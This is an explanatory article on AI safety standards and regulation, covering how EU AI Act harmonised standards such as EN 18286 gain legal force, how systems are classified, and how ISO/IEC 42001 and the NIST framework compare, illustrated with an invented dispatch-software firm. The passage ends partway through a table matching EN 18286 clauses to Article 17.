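# Technical and regulatory standards for AI safety: which exist, what they require and how firms apply them

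## What AI safety standards are and how they gain legal force

AI safety standards set out how to build, test, secure and supervise artificial intelligence so that it does not injure people or infringe their rights. Committees of engineers, company staff, officials and consumer representatives negotiate most of them. Following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. They matter because legislators write about AI in general terms. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689, as amended in July 2026) obliges companies to make certain systems accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not specify which error rate to measure, on whose data, or how an operator should be able to intervene. Standards are supposed to supply these details, and since October 2026 one of them has also had special legal status in the EU.

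### Standards, frameworks, codes and laws

People use the word "standard" loosely for all of this material. Strictly, a standard is a document, agreed by a recognised standards body, that sets requirements or guidance for repeated use. EU Regulation 1025/2012, the general law on European standardisation, includes in its definition that compliance is not compulsory. A framework is a structured set of practices that a government, company or association issues outside the formal standards process. The best known in this field is the AI Risk Management Framework (the "NIST framework") from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

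A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Companies, outside experts and authorities draw it up to show how to meet particular legal duties, and each company decides whether to sign. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for developers of models that can do many kinds of tasks. A law, by contrast, binds everyone within its scope.

The verbs in a standard show which clauses a company must meet to conform. The drafting rules of the international standards bodies reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. If a clause reads "the provider shall record every manual override", a company that keeps no such record does not conform. If the clause says "should" instead, the same company can still claim conformity, though an auditor may ask why it keeps no record.

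The choice of verb also has legal consequences. Documents that contain only guidance and recommendations cannot support a legal presumption of conformity, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's in-house scientists. A planned guide to the whole family of AI Act standards cannot support this presumption either. It will contain neither guidance nor requirements, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

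### Who writes them, and what they govern

Five bodies produce most of the standards and frameworks an AI company will encounter. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of the two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC, and its delegates come from national standards institutes. IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, writes standards in its own working groups. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint committee JTC 21, founded in June 2021, drafts the standards for the AI Act. ETSI, the third recognised European standards body, grew out of telecommunications, and its AI work is mainly on securing AI against attack. NIST, a measurement institute within the US Department of Commerce, publishes frameworks and test methods but is not a regulator.

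For a company with a product to ship, what a document governs matters more than who issued it. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework cover the organisation's policies, roles, records and reviews. A company can meet all the requirements of such a document and still sell a bad product, because nobody has examined the product. Documents on logging, human oversight or impact assessment govern a single system in its intended use. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice governs the model, before anyone has decided what to build on it. Test-method documents such as ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers classifier performance, describe how to measure a result but don't set a passing score. Vocabulary standards define terms.

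The European Commission judged that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and requested a new standard instead. According to the Joint Research Centre, international standards tend to manage risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act addresses risks to the health, safety and rights of individuals. CEN and CENELEC may still adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists an enquiry on this from November 2025. Adoption alone would not give the standard legal effect under the Act.

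The example firm and all figures about it are invented. It has 60 employees and sells software to dispatch centres in Germany and Texas. The software ranks emergency calls by urgency and is built on another company's language model. Organisation-level documents concern how the firm works, system-level documents concern the ranking software, and the model-level code mainly concerns the language model's supplier.

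### From a Commission request to a presumption of conformity

The AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, meaning AI in one of the Act's listed uses or regulated products. These duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that put the systems on the market under their own name. For these duties, the EU uses harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. These standards gain legal force in seven steps.

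1. The Commission sends a request. Without one, no later step can give a standard legal effect, as CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a training course for committee officers, explains. The operative text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It covers ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The standards bodies may refuse a request, but they cannot accept it conditionally.

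2. JTC 21 drafts the text. Experts join through their national institutes, and Commission officials attend as observers without drafting. The committee may build on ISO or IEC documents only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. Openness is a sore point: the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request of 27 November for improvement.

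3. National bodies comment and vote on an enquiry draft, which carries the prefix prEN. The draft on quality management, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out in October 2025, and the one on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), in May 2026. A second, formal vote normally follows. For the AI standards CEN and CENELEC decided to skip it whenever the enquiry result is positive and to hold the comments over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The shortcut saves time, but a first edition may go out with faults that commenters have already pointed out.

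4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. They adopted the one on quality management, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, as the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records. National members must then give it the status of a national standard without alteration. The German edition, from the standards institute DIN (2026), costs 149.80 euros and up.

5. The Commission assesses the text against its request and the Act. An annex to the standard matches individual clauses to individual legal requirements. A standard need not cover everything the law demands, but the annex has to reflect what it really covers.

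6. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard, which means that it publishes the reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. EN 18286 reached this point on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

7. From then on a presumption of conformity applies. Authorities must assume that whoever follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The assumption is open to rebuttal, but the burden of proof has moved: the authority has to show that something is wrong.

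Publication and citation are easy to confuse. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called EN 18286 the "first harmonized European standard" for the Act. A provider that adopted the standard that month could use it as guidance but had no presumption of conformity until October.

The presumption is also narrow. EN 18286 deals with Article 17 of the Act, on the provider's quality management system, so following it does not show that a system is accurate or properly supervised. Even Article 17 may fall outside the presumption. The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption in Article 40 as covering the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 as a way to show conformity with Article 17, and the Commission has cited it. It is unclear how a court would resolve this mismatch.

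The other standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the deadlines of April and August 2025 were both missed and that every standard except EN 18286 is still in development. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, after which, according to CEN-CENELEC's training course, the Commission has no legal basis for accepting standards under it. Changing a request requires a new one, which the course calls "not a quick exercise". If the remaining standards are not ready by the end of February, the Commission will have to renew the request to be able to accept them. The rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

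### What a firm may do instead, and what the Commission may do

A harmonised standard stays voluntary even after it is cited. If the example firm's software counts as high-risk, the firm may instead follow an enquiry draft, an ISO/IEC document or its own method, but it must then prove in its technical documentation that the result meets the Act. No standard has yet been cited for the Act's requirements on the system itself, so every provider has this burden of proof for risk management, data, logging and oversight.

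The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment to the AI Act known as the Omnibus, links the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. A high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfils the conditions in that law's Article 12(1) also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

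If the standards bodies do not produce a suitable standard, the European Commission can write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". *Article 41* of the EU AI Act allows this only if two conditions are met. First, the Commission has requested a standard, and the bodies declined, missed the deadline, or produced one that does not adequately address fundamental rights or does not follow the request. Second, the Official Journal contains no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements in question, and the Commission expects none within a reasonable period. The Commission must also consult the Act's advisory forum and take the text through a committee of member states.

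For high-risk systems, the first condition is met because the August 2025 deadline has passed. Whether the second is met is debatable while drafts are still going through enquiry. A recital of the Act adds that the Commission should consider whether a standard's technical complexity caused the delay before it uses this power (European Union, 2024). The Commission cannot yet use the power for general-purpose models because, as of October 2026, it had not requested any standard for them, so no body could have failed to deliver one.

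Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and the Commission must repeal them, or the overlapping parts, once it cites a standard on the same requirements. They are less voluntary than harmonised standards, however, because a provider that departs from them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, doubts in its policy brief *Common Specifications* that the drafting would match the openness and consensus of ordinary standards work, and notes that the relationship to international standards is uncertain.

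In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation for the general standardisation system, with firmer deadlines, a clearer fallback role for common specifications, and free access to standards developed under EU law. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the average standard would take four years instead of the current six. Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the proposal.

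### Statutes, contracts and courts

Elsewhere, voluntary documents gain force less formally. A legislature can give companies a reason to follow one by making compliance part of a legal defence. Texas's AI statute, for instance, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework.

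Contracts can make a standard binding more directly. If a dispatch centre in Germany requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification in a tender and the example firm signs the contract, the firm must meet the standard just as it must meet the delivery date. EU procurement law softens this a little, because a public buyer that specifies a standard must also accept an equivalent, but private customers can demand whatever certificate they like.

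When something has gone wrong and a court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, a published standard is useful evidence, for either side, of what a careful company would have done. But it does not settle the matter. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although carrying them was not yet general practice in the trade. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1998, in a dispute over sound insulation, that DIN standards are private technical rules that serve as recommendations and may lag behind accepted good practice. Neither case concerned AI, but the reasoning applies easily to a field where a standard takes years to write.

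### Fifteen documents compared

The table gives the edition or stage of each document. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists the three drafts marked prEN as still under development. "Certifiable" means that an outside body can issue a certificate of conformity. Guidance documents are not certifiable because they contain no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

| Document | Issuer | Governs | Intended user | Status | Certifiable | Legal effect |
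|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | ISO/IEC | Organisation | Any developer or user of AI | Edition of 2023 | Yes | No presumption under the AI Act; binds through contracts |
| ISO/IEC 42006, rules for certifiers | ISO/IEC | Organisation | Bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 | Edition of 2025 | No; certifiers seek accreditation | None directly |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management guidance | ISO/IEC | Organisation | Any developer or user of AI | Edition of 2023 | No | None directly |
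| NIST framework | NIST | Organisation | Any developer or user of AI | Version 1.0, 2023 | No | Can support a defence in Texas |
| NIST AI 600-1, generative AI profile | NIST | Organisation | Developers and users of generative AI | Edition of 2024 | No | Named in the Texas defence |
| EN 18286, quality management | CEN-CENELEC | Organisation | Providers of high-risk systems | In the Official Journal since October 2026 | Yes, in principle | Presumption of conformity |
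| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | ISO/IEC | System | Developers and users of AI | Edition of 2025 | No | None directly |
| IEEE 7001, transparency of autonomous systems | IEEE | System | Designers and assessors | Edition of 2021 | Assessment possible | None directly |
| prEN 18228, risk management | CEN-CENELEC | System | Providers of high-risk systems | Draft; enquiry from May 2026 | Not yet | None before citation |
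| prEN 18229, logging, transparency and human oversight | CEN-CENELEC | System | Providers of high-risk systems | Draft in three parts | Not yet | None before citation |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | CEN-CENELEC | System | Providers of high-risk systems | Draft | Not yet | None before citation |
| EN 304 223, baseline AI security | ETSI | Model and system | Developers and operators | European standard | Assessment possible | No presumption under the AI Act |
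| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Independent experts; Commission endorsement | Model | Providers of general-purpose models | In use since 2025 | No; companies sign it | Helps to show compliance; no presumption |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213, classifier performance | ISO/IEC | Test method | Testers | Edition of 2022 | No | None directly |
| ISO/IEC 22989, concepts and terms | ISO/IEC | Vocabulary | Everyone, including drafters of other standards | Edition of 2022 | No | None directly |

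## Working out which rules and standards apply

A firm first lists its AI systems. For each one, it determines its own role, classifies the system and notes the markets before matching rules and standards to it. The order matters because the AI Act sets a company's duties separately for each system, so the same firm can have a provider's full duties for one system and almost none for another.

### Listing the systems

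The inventory has to cover everything that meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which is roughly software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes tools the firm bought and tools its employees put together themselves. For each system, the firm records what it does, who made it, who uses it and where, and the promises made in its instructions and sales material. Those promises largely determine how the system is classified.

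The example firm first listed two systems, the ranking software and a call transcription module. An office manager then went through a year of card payments and found three more: a tool that scores job applicants, a coding assistant, and a support chatbot that two engineers had built for the website. Inventories tend to miss such systems because people start from the product catalogue and forget what the firm itself uses. Leaving out the applicant-scoring tool would have mattered because scoring applicants is a high-risk use.

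Not every AI law requires an inventory. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon's summary of Colorado's new statute, suggests keeping one anyway to make it easier to notify consumers and honour their rights.

### Fixing the role

Under the AI Act, a firm is usually either a provider or a deployer, which is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Importers and distributors have smaller duties. The example firm is the provider of the ranking software because it developed the system and sells it under its own name, even though another company trained the language model inside it. The dispatch centres are deployers. The example firm is itself a deployer of the applicant tool. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell into it, and those that provide high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU.

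Roles can change after a sale. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out three ways in which another company takes on a provider's duties under Article 25(1):

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

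A German radio dealer that sells the ranking software under its own brand becomes the software's provider, unless the contract allocates the duties differently. Changing a system's purpose can also make a firm its provider, and this is easier to miss. For example, a dispatch centre that sets up a general office assistant to sort incoming calls by urgency becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

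Under the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It does not have to do this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The dispatch centre with the office assistant could therefore have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

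Article 25(4) requires the example firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a small firm would get such an agreement from the publisher of a freely downloadable model.

A firm that further trains someone else's model can also become the provider of that model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the supplier used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model and the example firm used 2 × 10²⁰ to adapt it to emergency calls. The threshold is then 10²⁵ operations, fifty thousand times what the firm used, so the firm remains the provider of a system only.

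### Classifying each system

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways under Article 6 of the Act. Article 6(1) covers products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must be of a kind that needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Commission uses household gas appliances to illustrate what counts as a safety component. AI that tunes combustion to save energy has no safety purpose, but it counts if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating does not count. The Omnibus added nearly the same rule to the Act, under which software that serves only convenience, performance or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

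Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is covered only if its intended purpose matches a specific use on the list.

The provider defines the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. The Commission considers a system high-risk if its product examples promote high-risk uses, even if its terms of service exclude them. For general-purpose systems, the Commission goes further and treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents the system as broadly usable and does not consistently exclude those uses. That reading is open to challenge because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider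 specifies and treats foreseeable misuse separately.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, although it was due on 2 February. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, mentions no formal timetable for the final version, but the compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised to adopt it by the end of 2026. The vendor's account is probably more recent, since it includes the extension of the consultation to 23 July.

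There is little doubt that the ranking software is high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers the evaluation and classification of emergency calls, and the European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes a system that classifies calls to the emergency number 112 by urgency. This holds even if a human dispatcher makes the final decision. The same page lists as high-risk a tool that only alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call waiting in the queue. A tool that transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not covered because it does not evaluate the calls. But once the example firm's transcription module feeds the ranking, the Commission would assess the two as one system.

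### Claiming the Article 6(3) exemption

A provider may take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing visa documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, without changing the outcome.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
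- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that a case handler will need.

The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as health, reliability or behaviour. It also does not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

The European Commission reads the conditions narrowly. Software that assigns a score or ranking does more than a narrow procedural task, and software that produces a specific recommendation on a case does more than prepare the case. The example firm's product does both, and it probably also profiles callers, since it draws conclusions about their health from what they report. A tool that shows a commander the location and body temperature of casualties can qualify, as long as it does not rank the casualties.

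A provider that relies on the exemption assesses its own system. Before the sale, it must record the system's purpose, why the system matches Annex III, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry by deleting the summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. Buyers can now look up which condition a provider relies on but not its reasoning, which national authorities can still request. An authority can fine a provider that it finds misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

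Classification has proved hard in practice. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, sorted 106 company systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent not, and could not decide on the other 40 per cent. The Commission had estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk. These figures predate the final text of Article 6(3) and the worked examples in the Commission's 2026 draft. The undecided cases clustered in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. The Commission's examples cover all four areas, so the share of doubtful cases has probably shrunk, though by how much is unknown.

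### Is the ranking software also a medical device?

EU law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease or injury. The example firm can argue that its software ranks calls, including those about burglaries and fires, and does not assess patients. The argument is weaker for medical calls, because ranking them depends on estimating from reported symptoms who may be dying. The Commission's draft leaves triage tools in Annex III if they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis, which suggests that tools doing either belong under medical device law.

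The ranking software is high-risk in both cases, but the procedure differs. If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, the firm must follow the conformity procedure in the medical device rules under the Omnibus. The starting date may change too. The draft applies Annex III only where Article 6(1) does not apply, which suggests that the later date applies to regulated products. However, the Omnibus refers to systems that fall under both and does not specify which date governs them, so a cautious firm would plan for the earlier one.

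The example firm decides to describe its product as a tool for putting calls in order, and deletes the sentence "recognises cardiac arrest in seconds" from its brochure. New wording may not be enough if the software still calculates a probability of cardiac arrest internally, so the firm asks a specialist for a written opinion before the next sale. It must ask again for Texas, because the US Food and Drug Administration applies its own definition.

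### The dates after the Omnibus

The requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that sold one unit of a given type and model in time can go on selling identical units. This exemption has no end date for private users, but for high-risk systems intended for public authorities it ends on 2 August 2030, when providers and deployers must comply even if the design has not changed.

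The May draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems, but the Omnibus has since replaced that date. The example firm sold its first German licence, to a county dispatch centre, in September 2026. It would have missed the longer period under the old cut-off, but now has until August 2030, provided that it does not change the design. That may be difficult for a product built around a language model, because suppliers retire old models quickly and a firm that replaces the model doing the ranking will struggle to describe the design as unchanged. The firm therefore plans for December 2027 and treats August 2030 as a fallback.

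### Markets outside the EU

In the United States, which rules apply depends largely on the state. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as inciting crime or discriminating unlawfully. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and penalties for violations that cannot be fixed reach 200,000 dollars. The Act offers a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework, probably including ISO/IEC 42001, but the benefit is modest because few software suppliers have such intentions. Another 2025 Texas law, SB 1964, may matter more to the example firm. It requires the state's information department to write an ethics code, in line with the NIST framework, for public bodies that buy AI. Dispatch centres may well copy the code's terms into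 their tenders.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 offered firms a clearer reward for following standards. It required risk management programmes aligned with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and made following them part of a legal defence, but it never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legal news site LawFuel lists the mandatory programmes among the duties the legislature removed. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor that still recommends both frameworks, acknowledges that following them is no longer a legal defence in Colorado. The new law keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping for tools that materially influence decisions on matters such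 as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Penalties reach 20,000 dollars per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Montana requires operators that let AI control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk policy that takes account of the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, so their laws might apply to the example firm's model supplier but not to the firm itself.

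Federal law had not displaced any of these statutes by June 2026. Only Congress or a court can pre-empt state law, and GLACIS reports that neither had done so, though an executive order of December 2025, a Justice Department task force and a White House proposal of March 2026 all push for pre-emption. That pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, xAI sued over the old Colorado law in April, the Justice Department moved to intervene, and the state's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. The legislature replaced the law within weeks.

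China has more binding rules on AI than South Korea or Japan, the other two main Asian jurisdictions. Providers of public generative AI services in China must follow measures in force since 2023, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, has specified how to label AI-generated content since September 2025. Standards with the prefix GB are compulsory, while those marked GB/T are recommendations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records, although the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 carries no penalties, and the government's guidelines for business are voluntary.

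### Matching documents to the result

The AI Act also requires the example firm to support AI literacy among staff who work with any of these systems, but since the Omnibus the firm does not have to guarantee a particular level of literacy.

| System (invented) | Firm's role | Class under the AI Act | Date | Documents to work with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking software | Provider | High-risk: emergency calls | 2 December 2027; at the latest 2 August 2030 if the design stays unchanged | EN 18286; drafts prEN 18228, 18229 and 18282; NIST generative AI profile for Texas |
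| Transcription module | Provider | Not a listed use if sold alone; high-risk when it feeds the ranking | As for the ranking software when combined | As for the ranking software when combined |
| Applicant-scoring tool | Deployer | High-risk: recruitment | 2 December 2027, unless already on the market and unchanged | Supplier's instructions for use |
| Website chatbot | Provider | Not high-risk; users must know that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 | None required |
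| Coding assistant | Deployer | Not high-risk | None | None required |

Only the ranking software, with or without transcription, justifies buying and applying a set of standards. The table omits ISO/IEC 42001 because no law in the firm's two markets requires it, though a customer's contract might.

### When the purpose drifts

A system's classification is valid only as long as its purpose stays the same. Suppose a dispatch centre buys the transcription module alone. A shift leader later notices that the words "not breathing" appear on the screen within seconds, and tells staff to move those calls to the front of the queue. The centre is now using the module to prioritise calls, so it may have become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1).

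If the example firm's sales staff hear of the new use and put it in the next brochure, the firm adopts that purpose as its own and is then selling a high-risk system that it has never tested as one. The firm can guard against this with little effort by having the person responsible for classification read every brochure and tender before it goes out. Customers are harder to control, but the firm can write the permitted uses into the contract and ask at each renewal what the centre does with the transcripts.

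## Choosing and combining management frameworks

A management framework sets out who makes which decisions about an organisation's AI work, what staff must write down, and how the firm finds and corrects problems. Most firms choose among ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and EN 18286. Only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, and it has done so since its citation in October 2026.

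All three call for policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and reviews, but they differ on whose risks count and how much a firm may decide for itself.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The standard came out in December 2023 and has the same clause structure as ISO's other management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. A firm that already works to one of these can extend its audits, document control and management reviews to AI instead of starting again. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

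- Clause 4 (context): The firm establishes whether it develops, supplies or uses AI, who has a stake in that work and what they expect. It then decides which parts of the organisation the management system covers.
- Clause 5 (leadership): Top management adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and provides backing for the system.
- Clause 6 (planning): The firm sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its AI risks and chooses how to treat them. It also assesses what each system could do to individuals, groups and society, and sets objectives.
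- Clause 7 (support): The firm provides money, people, training and controlled documents.
- Clause 8 (operation): The firm carries out its plans, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes.
- Clause 9 (performance evaluation): The firm measures results and audits itself, and top management reviews the findings.
- Clause 10 (improvement): The firm corrects failures, removes their causes and keeps improving the system.

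These clauses set no error rate or other threshold for a product. The firm chooses its own objectives, risk criteria and scope, and the auditor checks whether the firm has a working system for pursuing them.

The scope deserves more attention from buyers than the certificate itself. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four of its services, including the model-hosting service Amazon Bedrock. Customers of its other AI services could not rely on it. The AI developer Anthropic announced its own certificate in January 2025. These announcements show that large suppliers consider the certificate worth having, but not how many firms follow the standard. Users of the NIST framework are even harder to count, because NIST neither certifies nor registers them.

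### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for dealing with risks, under nine headings.

| Heading | Controls | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 | 3 | The AI policy and its fit with the firm's other policies |
| A.3 | 2 | Roles, and a way for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing power and people that a system depends on |
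| A.5 | 4 | Assessing effects on individuals, groups and society |
| A.6 | 9 | The life cycle: requirements, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, documentation and event logs |
| A.7 | 5 | Data: acquisition, quality, origin and preparation |
| A.8 | 4 | Information for users and other parties, including about incidents |
| A.9 | 3 | Responsible use of AI systems |
| A.10 | 3 | Suppliers, customers and the division of responsibilities |

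A firm does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It uses its risk assessment to decide which controls it needs, and may take them from any source or design its own. It then checks its selection against Annex A for omissions. The firm records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. Annex B has guidance on putting each Annex A control into practice.

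Suppose the example firm wants a certificate for its ranking software alone. It includes 35 controls and excludes the three under A.9, arguing that dispatch centres use the software and the firm only supplies it. An auditor could well accept this. But the certificate would not cover the firm's applicant-scoring tool, which is also high-risk. The exclusion is honest and the statement records it, but a customer who sees only the logo on the firm's website will not know about it.

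### The NIST framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, divided into 72 outcomes that an organisation should be able to show. The Govern function covers the whole organisation, while the other three mostly apply to individual systems.

Govern has 19 outcomes on policies, accountability, staff, culture, outside feedback and suppliers. Map has 18 on establishing what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Measure has 22 on testing and tracking, with separate outcomes for qualities such as safety, security, privacy, explainability and fairness. Manage has 13 on deciding which risks to treat first, treating them, and responding when the system fails.

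For the ranking software, the firm would use Map to identify the case of a caller who speaks little German and describes chest pain in unusual words. It would use Measure to quantify how often the software ranks such calls too low. Under Manage, it would decide whether to fix the fault, warn dispatchers about it or stop ranking those calls. Under Govern, it would determine who has the authority to make that decision.

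The framework does not prescribe how much risk a firm may tolerate or require it to pursue every outcome, and NIST issues no certificate. In practice, firms use it mostly as a checklist. A firm can draw up a "current profile" of the outcomes it achieves now and a "target profile" of those it wants, then plan its work from the difference. The example firm finds 31 of the 72 outcomes in place, 24 partly in place and 17 missing (all figures are invented). It ranks the 41 unfinished outcomes by their likely effect on callers rather than by how easy they are to complete. Manage 2.4, on being able to disengage a system that does not perform as intended, comes first because a dispatcher who distrusts the ranking at night can switch it off only by phoning the firm.

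### The generative AI profile

A profile in the NIST sense can also adapt the framework to one technology or sector. NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile of July 2024, does this for systems that produce text, images or other content. It describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and suggests more than 200 actions, each tied to an outcome of the main framework.

Many of the 12 will not concern a given product. The ranking software is unlikely to help anybody build a chemical weapon or produce abusive images. Four of the risks do apply to it:

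- Confabulation, NIST's word for confident but false output, could put a symptom in the call summary that the caller never mentioned.
- Human-AI configuration covers dispatchers who trust the ranking too much, or too little.
- Harmful bias could push some groups of callers down the queue.
- Value chain and component integration covers faults that come in with the supplier's language model.

The firm can therefore skip most of the suggested actions, but it should record why. The Texas defence requires a company to comply "substantially" with the profile, and a dated list of reasons is better evidence of that than having no record.

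The firm should also keep a copy of the edition it used. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. Those subjects overlap with several of the profile's 12 risks. The Texas statute refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a revision could change what a firm must do to keep its defence. A revision would not affect the firm's duties in Germany, where the AI Act still requires providers to look for bias in their data. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, is a separate project that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

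### EN 18286 against Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, and paragraph 1 lists 13 things it must include. EN 18286 turns this list into requirements. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), matches its clauses to the list as follows, though the published edition numbers some clauses differently.

| Article 17(1) | Subject | Clauses in the draft | What the provider must do |
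|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance strategy | 4.4, 9.3.1–9.3.3 | Write down how it will comply and how it controls changes |
| (b) | Design | 8.3.1, 8.3.2 | Turn legal duties into requirements that engineers can verify |
| (c), (d) | Quality control and testing | 8.4 | Verify and validate each system against limits set in a test plan |
| (e) | Technical specifications | 4.4 | Choose a method for each legal requirement and justify it where no cited standard applies |
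| (f) | Data | 8.5 | Control data from acquisition to destruction or archiving |
| (g) | Risk management | 8.1 | Run a risk management system for each AI system |
| (h) | Monitoring after release | 9.4 | Collect and review experience from actual use |
| (i) | Serious incidents | 9.5 | Investigate and report within fixed periods |
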